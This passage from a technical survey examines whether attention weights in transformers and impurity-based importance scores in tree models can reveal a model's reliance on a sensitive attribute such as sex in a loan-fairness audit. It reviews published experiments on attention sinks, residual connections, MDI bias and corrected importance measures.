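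For ordinary tokens this correlation was only −0.06, so vector length does not systematically cancel their weights. The lengths still varied, typically by 22% around the average, and in the most uneven head the longest vector was about 13 times the shortest. Common words tended to have shorter vectors than rare ones (the correlation between rarity and length was 0.75), but rarity was almost unrelated to the weights. Since "she" and "he" are common words, BERT's weights would tend to overstate their contribution, and an auditor could raise a false alarm.

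### An exact comparison in a one-layer model

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, worked out how attention relates to two kinds of explanation that do test the model. Their network classifies texts with a single attention layer, followed by a linear final layer. With one head, the gradient of the output $f$ with respect to word $t$ is

$$\nabla_t f = \alpha_t \left[\, W_v^\top w + \frac{w^\top (v_t - \bar v)}{\sqrt{d}}\; W_k^\top q \,\right]$$

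Here $w$ holds the weights of the final layer, $v_t$ is the word's value vector, and $\bar v$ is the attention layer's output, the weighted average of all value vectors. The matrix $W_v$ produces the value vectors, and $W_k$ produces the keys, the vectors of length $d$ that the attention layer compares with the query $q$ to set the attention weights. The first term in the brackets is the effect of changing the word's value vector, and the second is the effect of changing how much attention the word gets.

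The weight $\alpha_t$ multiplies both terms. In this network, a word with almost no attention therefore has almost no gradient unless the bracket is very large, so a low weight does indicate that small changes to the word hardly matter.

The other explanation is LIME, which removes random sets of words from a text, records the model's outputs and fits a linear formula to them. For long texts without repeated words, Lopardo and colleagues show that LIME's score for a word is approximately

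$$\tfrac{3}{2}\, w^\top (\alpha_t v_t - \alpha_h v_h)$$

where $h$ stands for the placeholder that replaces a removed word. Both explanations contain a term proportional to $\alpha_t\, w^\top v_t$, and this is where they agree with attention: other things being equal, a larger weight means a larger score. The shared term may help to explain why Jain and Wallace found some correlation between weights and gradients in trained classifiers.

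Other importance methods disagree with attention because of the factor $w^\top v_t$, where $w$ is the final layer's weight vector and $v_t$ is the word's value vector. This factor can be negative but attention weights cannot, so attention does not distinguish words that support a prediction from words that oppose it. The factor can also be zero. If the final layer uses only the first of two numbers, a word with value vector (0, 5) adds nothing to the prediction, even with an attention weight of 0.9. In one example from the paper, a classifier predicts the sentiment of a sentence that contains "questionable" and "popular". Every method marked "questionable" as important, but only LIME and one version of the gradient showed that it pushed the prediction toward negative. Only attention ranked "popular" as the most important word.

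The gradient describes the effect of small changes, but an auditor replaces whole words, and the new word may get a very different weight. Suppose "they" has a weight of 0.01 in an applicant's letter, and the auditor replaces it with "she", whose score before the softmax is higher by 5. The softmax multiplies the word's odds by $e^5$, or about 148, and its weight rises to 0.60. Even in a one-layer model, the auditor could not have predicted this rise from the weight of "they".

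Lopardo and colleagues caution that their formulas may not hold for deeper networks. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, stack dozens of attention layers with non-linear steps between them.

### Words that act through their neighbours

From the second layer on, attention mixes vectors that already contain information from other words. Suppose a letter begins "She repaid", and after the first layer the vector at "repaid" is 70% "repaid" and 30% "she". If the second layer gives all of its attention to the position of "repaid", "she" still supplies 30% of the result. An auditor who looked up "she" in the second layer's weights would find a zero and might conclude that the model does not rely on the word.

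Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured this mixing in BERT on 408 examples with an average of 58 tokens. They used gradients to estimate each input token's share of the total influence on each vector inside the network. The token at a vector's own position had a median share of 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last.

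Despite these figures, the word labels on an attention chart still have meaning. Even in the last two layers, the original token was the largest single contributor for 70% of the vectors. A simple linear transformation identified 93% of the original tokens from the last layer's vectors. A weight on the position of "she" therefore concerns "she", but weights on other positions may also concern that word.

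### Different weights with the same output

Brunner and colleagues also proved that for long texts, infinitely many sets of weights give the same output. A BERT head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors, each with 64 numbers. A new set of weights that gives the same output must match all 64 numbers and still sum to one, which makes 65 conditions. A text of 128 tokens has 128 weights, so they can still vary in at least 63 dimensions. The weights must also stay non-negative, but the softmax makes every original weight strictly positive, so small enough changes meet this condition.

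Different attention weights can produce the same output. If three words have the one-number value vectors 0, 1 and 2, the weights 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45 give an output of 1, and so do the weights 0.10, 0.80 and 0.10. The middle word's weight is eight times as large in the second set, but the later layers receive the same input.

Brunner and colleagues propose subtracting the part of the weights that cancels out in the sum, and call the rest "effective attention". It equals raw attention for texts of up to 64 tokens and diverges from it as texts get longer. In BERT, the subtraction removed the peak of attention on the token that marks the end of a passage.

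*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues, 2021) points out a gap in the proof. A head computes its weights from queries and keys, which are short vectors, so it cannot produce every set of weights that would give the same output. The weights are therefore closer to unique than the proof suggests, although the paper finds that they are not always unique. Bhardwaj and colleagues also designed transformers with longer value vectors, which make the weights unique for longer texts, and report no loss of performance on ten text-classification data sets.

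This problem is less serious for an audit than it sounds, because it concerns the output for one fixed text. If the middle word in the example changes so that its value rises from 1 to 3, the first set of weights gives 1.2 and the second gives 2.6. Two heads can therefore agree on the original text but rely on a word to different degrees, and here the head with the larger weight relies on it more. Non-uniqueness prevents anyone from working out the weights from the output, but it does not by itself make the weights uninformative about reliance.

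### Many heads, many layers and a path around attention

A transformer adds the input of each attention layer back to the layer's output. This bypass, called a residual connection, carries every token's vector forward regardless of the attention weights. A language model that predicts the next word from the last position can therefore use the last word of the text even if every head gives it a weight of zero.

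In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) measured how much the bypass matters in BERT and a related model, RoBERTa. For each position, they calculated what share of an attention layer's result came from other tokens and what share from the token already there. They then repeated the calculation with more of the layer's parts included.

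| Parts included | From other tokens, BERT | From other tokens, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Weights and value vectors | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Weights, value vectors and bypass | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| All of these and normalization | 18.8% | 16.2% |

Normalization rescales each vector after the addition. The full calculation shows that about four fifths of what is at a position stays the same through a layer, although the weights alone suggest that nearly all of it is replaced with material from other tokens. The share from other tokens was higher in a very small version of BERT (37%) and lower in a large one (15%).

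These results seem to conflict with those of Brunner and colleagues, who found that only 30.6% of a vector came from its own token after one layer. But Brunner and colleagues add up the sizes of dozens of separate influences, whereas Kobayashi and colleagues first add the other tokens' vectors together, so opposing ones cancel. Calculating either figure requires more information than the attention weights provide.

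An auditor who wants one score per word also has to combine the weights from different heads. BERT has 144 heads, each with its own weights for every pair of tokens. Taking the average can rank words differently from taking the maximum. If one of ten heads gives "she" a weight of 0.9 and the others give it zero, "she" has an average of 0.09 and a maximum of 0.9. A word with a weight of 0.2 in every head would rank above "she" by average but below it by maximum. Neither method accounts for how much the later layers use each head.

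In principle one can trace a word's influence through all layers at once. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, derive an upper limit on how strongly the vector at position $j$ after $L$ layers responds to a small change in the input at position $i$:

$$\left\| \frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}} \right\| \le C^L \sum_{\text{routes } i \to j} \bar\alpha^{(L)} \cdots \bar\alpha^{(1)}$$

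A route is a sequence of positions through which information can travel, one per layer. Each factor $\bar\alpha$ is the attention weight of one step, summed over the heads, plus a term for the bypass if that step stays at the same position.

A limit near zero would help an auditor by ruling out any noticeable response to small changes. But the sum is multiplied by $C^L$, where the constant $C$ depends on the network's other parts. With $C = 2$ and 12 layers, this factor is already 4,096. Barbero and colleagues also treat the attention weights as fixed when the input changes, to keep the formula readable. The limit therefore leaves out the effect in the earlier example, where replacing "they" with "she" raised the word's weight from 0.01 to 0.60.

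### Measuring each token's contribution

Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, propose a score that includes the length and direction of the value vector:

$$c_{ij} = \alpha_{ij} \cdot \frac{\|\tilde v_j\|}{\|o_i\|} \cdot \cos(o_i, \tilde v_j)$$

Here $\tilde v_j$ is the value vector of token $j$ and $o_i$ is the output at position $i$. The cosine is 1 if these vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. The contributions sum to one, as attention weights do, but they can be negative. In the two-word case, the contributions are 0.23 and 0.77 when the words' vectors are aligned, and −0.43 and 1.43 when they are opposed.

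To see which factor matters most, Cunningham and Muça Cirone calculated how well each one predicts the contributions in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta. For all tokens except the first in a text, the attention weight alone explained 45% of the variance. Multiplying the weight by the relative length of the value vector raised this share to 58%. Multiplying it by the cosine instead raised the share to 83%, so direction matters more than length. For the first token, the attention weight explained only 8%.

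They then tested the scores on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen3 and DeepSeek), using school mathematics problems and educational web pages. In every layer and head, they ranked the tokens by a score, removed the top-ranked ones by setting their value vectors to zero, and measured how much worse the model predicted the text. They repeated this with the bottom-ranked tokens. If a score is good, removing the top-ranked tokens should make predictions much worse, and removing the bottom-ranked ones should have little effect. Contribution weights did best, followed by attention multiplied by vector length, then raw attention. Llama's accuracy on question-answering tasks also held up best when they used contribution weights to choose which low-ranked tokens to remove.

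Two features of the tests favour the new score. Setting a value vector to zero removes exactly the term that the contribution weight measures and leaves the other tokens' weights unchanged. The main tests also protected certain tokens from removal, mainly the first one in each text, which affects how attention performs.

### Attention sinks

Language models give much of their attention to the first token of a text, whatever it is. Often this token is only a marker for the start of the text. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Barbero and colleagues report that in a typical prompt, almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B goes to the start marker. Cunningham and Muça Cirone report that the first token in the 8-billion-parameter Llama has an average attention weight of 0.708 but a contribution of only 0.142, about a fifth as much. They list identical figures for a 3-billion-parameter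 model, so one of the two entries may be a copying error. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the figures are 0.632 and 0.243.

Sinks distort an attention chart in two ways. If the first token of a 100-token letter receives 0.708 of the attention, the other 99 tokens average 0.003 each, so every word that an auditor might care about has a tiny bar. And if the letter has no start marker and begins with "Mrs", that title may get a tall bar only because it comes first.

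*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) confirmed that the sink in GPT-2, an older language model from OpenAI, depends on position. Erasing the first token's identity left 99.7% of the sink intact, but replacing the signal that marks the first position with the one for the second left only 3%. The paper adds that other models must produce sinks by other means, because each component it identified in GPT-2 is missing from some model that still has a sink.

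Attention sinks arise partly because the softmax forces a head's weights to sum to one, so the head must put weight on some token even when it has nothing useful to add. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, trained models of up to 1 billion parameters with a form of attention whose weights need not sum to one, and no sinks appeared. With ordinary attention, they found sinks even in a 14-million-parameter model, and even when the text was random tokens. The first token's value vectors were much shorter than those of other tokens, so attention to it adds little to the output.

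Barbero and colleagues explain why this is useful to a model. Each attention layer mixes the tokens' vectors, and after many layers the vectors can become so alike that information is lost. A head that puts its attention on a token with a short value vector mixes in almost nothing. For example, one head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start marker, whose value vector is the shortest.

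If this explanation is right, sinks should be stronger in deeper models and in models that process longer texts, where over-mixing is a greater risk. Both predictions held. In Llama 3.1 8B, 46% of heads gave the first token more than 0.8 of their attention on average; in the 405-billion-parameter version, 78% did. Small models that Barbero and colleagues trained on passages of 128 tokens had practically no sinks, while those trained on longer passages had strong sinks. In Gemma, changing "greatest" to "best" in a paragraph about Shakespeare altered the other tokens' vectors much more when the start marker was missing.

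An auditor cannot always remove the problem by ignoring the first token. Diffusion language models start from masked tokens and fill them in over many rounds, and *One Token Is Enough* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes how the sink moves from token to token between rounds. An auditor can still recognize sinks by their short value vectors, which in a model called LLaDA had an average length of 2.36, compared with 7.60 for other tokens. Adding a permanent token to serve as the sink improved a model of 0.5 billion parameters on seven of eight benchmarks.

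A sink contributes little to the output, yet deleting it can make the model's predictions much worse. Barbero and colleagues trained a small model with a start marker at the beginning of every passage and then ran it without the marker. The sink disappeared, and the model's prediction error rose from 2.69 to 7.56, roughly the difference between choosing among 15 equally likely tokens and 1,900. A model trained without a fixed marker used whichever token came first as its sink, and removing the marker made almost no difference.

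The sink's vector is short, but it still affects the model's predictions. As Cunningham and Muça Cirone shrank it towards zero in Llama 3.1 8B, the predictions steadily got worse. The vector points partly in the opposite direction to the other tokens' vectors, and the researchers argue that it cancels the small, meaningless contributions that build up from many weak attention weights.

The same problem affects their removal tests. When they allowed sinks to be removed, deleting the tokens with the most attention made the models collapse at once. In these tests, more damage means a better ranking, so this result favours raw attention. They protected the sinks in the main tests because these tokens carry no meaning, which is reasonable for an auditor who wants to know about words such as "she". But the finding that attention gives the worst ranking then applies only to tokens that aren't sinks.

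In the two-word case, a token contributes little to the output but still matters a great deal. The first word, with a weight of 0.9 and a vector of length 0.1, supplies only 23% of the output of 0.39. Deleting it from the text makes the softmax give the second word a weight of 1, and the output rises to 3. Deleting the second word instead lowers the output to 0.1. The changes are 2.61 and 0.29, which have the same nine-to-one ratio as the attention weights. With more than two words the match is no longer exact, but a word can still affect the output by taking attention away from the others. An auditor who cleared the first word because of its small contribution would make a false clearance.

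## Simulations in which the right ranking is known

Researchers can check an importance score against the truth by simulating the data. They decide which features influence the label, train a forest, and see whether those features score highest. Many such tests build on a design by Strobl and colleagues, one version of which closely resembles an audit for a yes/no attribute such as sex.

### One informative binary feature

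Strobl and colleagues generated 120 cases with a yes/no label and five features. One feature was continuous, and the others had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. In the "null case", no feature was related to the label, so a sound measure should score all five equally. In the "power case", only the binary feature mattered. The probability of a "yes" was 0.5 − r in one of its groups and 0.5 + r in the other, where r was 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 or 0.20. If the feature were a borrower's sex and the label were loan repayment, the weakest signal would mean that 45% of men and 55% of women repay, and the strongest that 30% and 70% do. They ran each simulation 1,000 times.

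MDI failed in both cases. In the null case, it gave higher average scores to the continuous feature and those with many categories. The number of times the trees split on each feature showed the same bias, though less strongly. For the power case, the paper gives MDI results only at the strongest signal. Even there, the binary feature's average score was only slightly higher than in the null case, and MDI still favoured the useless features with many values. Loecher (2020), in *Unbiased Variable Importance for Random Forests*, repeated the power case with r = 0.15 and found that the binary feature had the lowest average MDI of the five features.

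The error rates that Strobl and colleagues report for new cases show that the forest relied on the binary feature despite its low score. Nothing else in the data predicts the label, so a forest that ignored this feature would be wrong half the time. At the strongest signal, the forest was wrong 40.3% of the time. The other features are independent of the binary one, so if the forest predicts "yes" more often in one group than in the other, the binary feature must be the cause. For an error rate e and signal strength r, the difference between the groups is (0.5 − e)/r, which here is 0.097/0.2, or 0.49. Switching the binary feature would therefore change at least 49% of the predictions on average, so an auditor who cleared this forest because of a low MDI would be wrong.

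The table gives this minimum for each signal strength. It also shows how often permutation importance ranked the binary feature first, the only ranking result the paper reports for all four strengths.

| "Yes" rate in the two groups | Predictions that switching the field would change (ordinary forest) | Permutation importance ranks it first (ordinary forest) | Permutation importance ranks it first (conditional forest) |
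|---|---|---|---|
| 45% and 55% | at least 11% | 19% of runs | 37% of runs |
| 40% and 60% | at least 18% | 41% | 73% |
| 35% and 65% | at least 33% | 70% | 94% |
| 30% and 70% | at least 49% | 93% | 99% |

Conditional forests are modified random forests, described below. Guessing among the five features would rank the binary one first in 20% of runs, so permutation importance from an ordinary forest was no better than guessing when the signal was weakest.

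### Permutation importance is right on average but varies

In the null case, permutation importance averaged close to zero for every feature, as it should. But the scores varied from run to run, most of all for the feature with 20 categories. Ordinary trees split on features with many categories more often and closer to the top, where a split affects more cases. Shuffling such a feature therefore changes more predictions, and accuracy may go up or down by chance.

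The errors cancel out over 1,000 runs, but an auditor usually has only one model. In any single run, a useless feature with 20 categories can outscore the binary feature that the forest uses. Dividing each score by its standard deviation, as some software does by default, helped only a little, raising the success rate from 19% to 23% at the weakest signal and from 93% to 96% at the strongest.

Strobl and colleagues also advise repeating the calculation with several random seeds, because each shuffle gives a slightly different score. Repetition averages out these differences, but it can't remove chance patterns that the forest learned from its training data.

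### More cases and deeper trees

A sample of 120 is tiny for a bank. Zhou and Hooker (2020), in *Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods*, used the same five kinds of feature with 1,000 cases, 100 repetitions and trees at most five levels deep. In their null case, all five useless features received positive MDI scores, as the theory predicts.

They then strengthened the binary feature's signal in steps. For a yes/no label, MDI ranked the feature first only when its correlation with the label exceeded 0.2, which corresponds to "yes" rates of 40% and 60% for the feature's two values. For a numerical label, the feature had to shift the label's average by more than 0.6 standard deviations of the noise, which means explaining about 8% of the label's variance. MDI can thus find a binary feature if there are enough cases, the trees are fairly shallow and the signal is not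 too weak.

Deeper trees make the ranking worse. In a harder test, Zhou and Hooker used ten features with increasing numbers of values, and again only the binary one carried information. The "yes" rates for its two values were 45% and 55%, the same gap as in the earlier loan example, where sex came last in a single tree. The binary feature ranked 4.1 out of ten on average when trees were three levels deep, and last in all 100 repetitions when they were ten levels deep.

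Li and colleagues varied the minimum leaf size instead. They trained forests of 300 trees on 200 cases, where the "yes" rate was one third in one of the binary feature's groups and two thirds in the other. The scores of the useless features fell sharply as the minimum rose from 1 to 50, which is what the researchers' bound on noise credit predicts.

Their larger simulation has 1,000 cases and 50 features, each with 2 to 51 values. In each of 40 repetitions, they picked five relevant features from the ten with the fewest values, which is the hardest situation for MDI. They measured success by AUC, here the chance that a randomly chosen relevant feature outscores a randomly chosen useless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. With single-case leaves and a yes/no label, MDI had an AUC of 0.12, so the useless feature outscored the relevant one in 88% of such pairs, and an auditor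 would have done better by reversing the ranking.

More data alone does not remove the bias if the trees are fully grown. Li and Melikechi (2026), in *Just add noise*, prove this for a label that is the sum of a continuous feature's effect, a binary feature's effect and random noise, all independent. If all three have the same variance, the two features matter equally. But as the number of cases grows, the continuous feature's share of MDI approaches two thirds and the binary feature's approaches one third, because the continuous feature gets all the credit for fitting the noise, as in the earlier loan example. By the same theorem, if the continuous feature were useless and the binary one explained 10% of the variance, the useless feature's share would still approach 90%.

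### Correlated features and the limits of TreeSHAP

Most of these designs use independent features, but Agarwal, Kenney and colleagues (2025) tested correlated ones in *Integrating Random Forests and Generalized Linear Models for Improved Accuracy and Interpretability*. They generated 250 cases with 100 continuous features. Fifty features were correlated with one another, and six of those determined the label. The other fifty were independent and had no effect on the label. The researchers varied the correlation from 0.5 to 0.99 and compared five importance measures over 50 repetitions.

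When the six real features explained 40% of the label's variance, every measure ranked them above the independent useless features, but the margin was small for MDI and for TreeSHAP, a fast way to compute Shapley values for trees. When the real features explained only 10% of the variance and the correlation was high, MDI and TreeSHAP ranked the useless features above them. Permutation importance and two corrected versions of MDI still ranked the real features first.

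This seems to contradict Scornet's remark that trees favour correlated features and so give them higher scores. The difference probably comes from the amount of noise. When the label has little noise, a correlated feature's score rises because of the signal it shares with other features. In this simulation, up to 90% of the variance was noise, and every split adds to its feature's score by fitting some of that noise. Correlated features offer nearly the same splits, so each is chosen less often than an independent feature. Agarwal and colleagues confirmed that the share of splits on correlated features fell as the correlation rose.

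They also ran a test close to the power case, with 50 to 1,000 observations and five features, of which only a binary one was informative. Every measure except plain MDI, including TreeSHAP, identified that feature. TreeSHAP did worse in the 50-feature simulation by Li and colleagues, with an AUC of 0.55 for a yes/no label and 0.33 for a numerical one.

A newer variant computes a range for each Shapley value and uses a pessimistic estimate from that range. In the experiments in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026), this lowered the importance assigned to useless features with many distinct values, though the paper does not present it as a complete solution.

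### How the corrected measures work

**Conditional inference trees.** An ordinary tree chooses the feature and the cut point together, which favors features with many possible cut points. A conditional inference tree first tests each feature for an association with the label, using a p-value that accounts for the number of categories. It then looks for the best cut point on the selected feature. *Conditional Inference Trees and Forests for Feature Selection* (2026) uses a permutation test for the first step and then adds up impurity drops in the usual way, which reduces the advantage of features with many values.

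Strobl and colleagues found that this was not enough by itself. Random forests usually train each tree on a bootstrap sample, which draws cases with replacement, so some cases appear two or three times and others not at all. The duplicates exaggerate chance associations, especially for features with many categories, where each category holds few cases. A larger sample does not help. The researchers therefore trained each tree on 63.2% of the cases, drawn without replacement. With both changes, the trees chose all five useless features about equally often, and permutation importance identified the binary feature more reliably (last column of the first table). The conditional forest was slower, taking 4.82 seconds on a data set of 876 cases, compared with 0.18 seconds for the ordinary one.

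**Out-of-bag impurity.** The cases that a tree's bootstrap sample leaves out, about a third of the total, are called out-of-bag. They offer a fresh test of every split. Zhou and Hooker replace the Gini impurity of a node with

$$H' = 1 - p\,p' - (1-p)(1-p')$$

where $p$ is the share of "yes" labels among the training cases at the node and $p'$ is the share among the out-of-bag cases. This is the chance that a random training case and a random out-of-bag case have different labels.

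Suppose half of the applicants at a node repaid, and a split on a useless feature produces two equal branches that by luck have repayment rates of 80% and 20%. Ordinary impurity falls from 0.5 to 0.32, so the feature gets a credit of 0.18. If the out-of-bag repayment rate is 50% in both branches, $H'$ stays at 0.5 and the credit is zero. If the out-of-bag cases show the opposite pattern, the credit is −0.18. Over many splits on a useless feature, the positive and negative credits cancel on average.

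Recalculating the ordinary impurity drop on fresh cases barely helps, because a chance difference between two branches still raises a feature's score. Li and colleagues avoid this by writing MDI as a covariance. They compute a feature's contributions from the training cases, but take the covariance of those contributions with the labels of the out-of-bag cases. Loecher instead adds a penalty to a node's impurity when its training and out-of-bag rates differ. These corrected scores still vary more for features with many values, so a useless feature of this kind can rank first in a single run, as it can with permutation importance.

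**Shadow features.** Sandri and Zuccolotto (2008) add artificial features that have the same structure as the real ones but no connection with the label. Sex, for example, gets a shadow with two values, and income gets one with hundreds. Any importance score for a shadow feature must come from fitting noise, so they subtract it from the real feature's score. Nembrini and colleagues (2018) developed a faster version for the software package ranger. In Zhou and Hooker's ten-feature test, this version gave the binary feature an average rank between 1.5 and 2.5, compared with 10 for plain MDI in deep trees.

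MDI+, proposed by Agarwal and colleagues, builds on the fact that a tree's predictions equal those of a linear regression in which every split is a variable. In this regression, the MDI of sex divided by the variance of the label is the share of variance that the splits on sex alone explain in the training data. MDI+ makes three main changes to the regression. It adds the original feature next to its splits, shrinks the coefficients to limit overfitting, and predicts each case with coefficients estimated without that case. In simulations that combined real feature tables with artificial labels, MDI+ often improved the AUC by more than 10% over the next best measure.

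Li and Melikechi jitter the category codes by adding a tiny random number to each row's code, so one man might have the value 0.00003 and another −0.00007. The tree can then split the men repeatedly, and the sex column gets credit for fitting noise, just as income does. Jittering left the forests' prediction errors essentially unchanged on 51 data sets.

Li and colleagues ran the largest comparison of these methods that includes both deep and shallow trees. Besides their 50-feature simulation, they used measurements of 80 biomolecules at 3,912 places in the fruit fly genome, with artificial labels that depended on five of the features. The table shows the AUC for yes/no labels. Deep trees could have as few as one case per leaf, while shallow trees needed at least 100.

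| Measure | Simulated, deep | Simulated, shallow | Genomic, deep | Genomic, shallow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain MDI | 0.12 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Impurity simply recalculated out of bag | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Out-of-bag covariance | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Out-of-bag impurity with the formula for H′ | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Shadow features (ranger) | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
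| Conditional forest | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| TreeSHAP | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Permutation importance | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

Permutation importance did badly because the forests predicted poorly, so shuffling even a relevant feature reduced accuracy only slightly. It did better when the researchers strengthened the signal. Corrections can't recover a signal that the data barely contain. When the labels were numerical and the noise had 100 times the variance of the signal, the best measure reached only 0.54 with deep trees on the simulated features. Plain MDI scored 0.09, the simple out-of-bag recalculation 0.10 and TreeSHAP 0.33, so these three usually ranked useless features above relevant ones. The remaining measures did about as well as guessing.

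### What the right ranking leaves out

In these tests, a measure scores well if it finds the features that predict the label. But a forest that has memorized noise also relies on useless features. At the strongest signal in the power case, the best possible error rate was 30%, and the ordinary forest's was 40.3%. Some of its predictions must therefore have followed the useless features, and a measure that assigned those features no importance would describe the data better than it described the forest.

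Several corrections also describe a different model from the one under audit. Conditional forests, jittering and added shadow features require the auditor to train a new forest, and MDI+ keeps the old splits but recalculates the predictions. The new model may rely on the attribute more or less than the original does. At the strongest signal, Strobl and colleagues' conditional forest had an error rate of 33.8%. By the same calculation as before, switching the binary field would change at least 81% of its predictions, compared with at least 49% for the ordinary forest. Out-of-bag corrections can use the bank's own forest if the bank still has the training data and knows which cases each tree left out.

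Features in real data are also more closely related to one another than in most simulated tables. Before the genomic test, Li and colleagues shuffled the useless features to break their links with the relevant ones, because a forest could otherwise use a useless feature in place of a relevant one. A bank cannot break such links in its applicants' data, where sex is related to occupation, income and much else. An auditor also doesn't know how strongly a real model's label depends on sex. The success rates in the power case range from 19% to 99% depending on that strength and the method, so none of them can be used as the error rate of an actual audit.

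### When plain MDI ranks features well

Plain MDI works best when all features are of the same type. Strobl and colleagues exempt data sets from their criticism if all features are continuous, as in most gene-expression studies, or all have the same number of categories. Li and Melikechi prove a version of this for continuous features, showing that useless ones that are statistically interchangeable each receive the same share of MDI on average.

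Large leaves also help. In the genomic test, where all the features were continuous, plain MDI had an AUC of 0.97 with at least 100 cases per leaf and a numerical label. Every other measure scored between 0.97 and 0.99, so correcting MDI would have improved it very little. With single-case leaves, plain MDI fell to 0.71, while the out-of-bag corrections stayed at 0.98 or above.

Corrections can make rankings worse. Agarwal and colleagues found that, with fully grown trees, plain MDI ranked features better than the out-of-bag covariance on gene-expression data with at most 472 cases and 1,000 genes. They suspect that such trees overfit so badly that the out-of-bag scores become unstable. In a separate study of 24 cancer drugs, the out-of-bag covariance and permutation importance also gave less stable lists of top genes than the other measures, which use more of the cases.

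A table of loan applications does not meet the main condition because it mixes yes/no fields with amounts of money. An auditor might still learn something by comparing the bar for sex only with the bars for other yes/no fields. Li and Melikechi simulated 200 cases with 25 continuous and 25 binary features, of which five of each type were relevant. An ordinary forest often ranked all the continuous features above all the binary ones. A ranking that did this but was otherwise perfect would have an AUC of 0.75. The forest scored 0.80 with independent features, which suggests that it ordered the features well within each type and made most of its errors when ranking one type against the other. When each binary feature was correlated with a continuous one, its AUC dropped to about 0.71. Jittering once before training raised these figures to between 0.86 and 0.94.

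### Gradient-boosted trees

Many tabular models today use gradient boosting, which builds trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it. Li and Melikechi included XGBoost, a popular version, in the same simulation. With default settings it ranked the features substantially better than the ordinary forest, and jittering made little difference. The preference for continuous features therefore seems weaker in XGBoost. This fits Loecher's observation that the bias is most pronounced in deep trees, since XGBoost's default trees are shallower than a forest's.

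Correlated features cause a different problem in boosting. Once an early tree has split on one of them, the errors that remain still contain some of that feature's signal, so later trees tend to choose it again. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) derives a formula for how much this overweights the feature that comes first:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{1}{1 - \alpha\rho^2}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the features and $\alpha$ is the share of the signal that one tree captures, about 0.64 for trees with a single split. At a correlation of 0.9 the ratio is about 2.1, so one of two nearly interchangeable features gets about twice the weight of the other. The effect does not grow steadily with depth. In the paper's XGBoost simulations, trees three levels deep spread their splits more evenly across the group, but trees ten levels deep produced a ratio of about 2.2 at a correlation of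 only 0.3.

Small details of training can affect which feature ranks first. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) finds that Shapley values, too, concentrate on an arbitrary feature in a correlated group, and that two models with different settings but similar accuracy can rank the features quite differently. If a bank retrains its boosted model, the auditor can't reuse the old ranking, even if the new model is just as accurate.

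## Experiments that alter attention or remove inputs

Researchers have tested attention weights in trained networks in two ways. Some changed the weights but kept the text the same, to see whether the output changed. Others removed words, or the vectors that represent them, and checked whether removing the most attended ones changed the output most. Removing words comes closer to testing what auditors want to know, which is how the word itself affects the output rather than how its attention weight does.

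### Attention compared with gradients and word removal

Jain and Wallace began the debate in 2019 with experiments of both kinds. They trained networks to classify film reviews, news articles, tweets and hospital discharge summaries, to answer questions about a text, and to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their main encoder was recurrent and read the text word by word in both directions, so each word's vector also carried information about surrounding words. They compared it with a much simpler "averaging" encoder, in which a word's vector depended only on that word.

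For every test text, they ranked the words by attention weight, by gradient, and by how much the prediction changed when they deleted the word (the "leave-one-out" score). They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings have a τ of 1, and unrelated ones average 0. The table shows the average τ for five of the tasks, with a range where the classes differ.

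| Task | Attention and gradients, recurrent encoder | Attention and leave-one-out, recurrent encoder | Attention and gradients, averaging encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Baseball or hockey (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in discharge summaries | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Acute or chronic anemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
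| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

These figures are easier to judge as success rates. If an auditor picks two words at random from a film review, a τ of 0.30 means that, ignoring ties, the word with more attention also has the larger effect on the prediction 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On 20 Newsgroups, the rate is 53% to 57%. With the averaging encoder, attention and gradients put about 83% of word pairs in the same order on both data sets.

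Jain and Wallace suspect that attention weights agree poorly with other importance measures because the recurrent encoder mixes the words before the network computes their weights. They held the attention weights fixed when they computed the gradients, which leaves out any effect a word has by changing those weights. Leave-one-out scores include that effect, and the results were similar. Attention weights also correlated more strongly with leave-one-out scores under the averaging encoder than under the recurrent one, by about 0.375 on average.

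A low τ could reflect noise. Most words in a long review hardly matter, so their ranking is close to random, which would lower τ even if attention was highest on the few important words. Jain and Wallace concede that agreement on the top few words may be strong. They reply that the same noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores, yet on average that agreement was more than 0.2 higher than attention's agreement with either. If the concession is right, a short bar for "she" would show that the word is not among the most influential in the letter, but it would not show that the model complies with a rule that forbids even slight use of sex.

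### Different weights, same prediction

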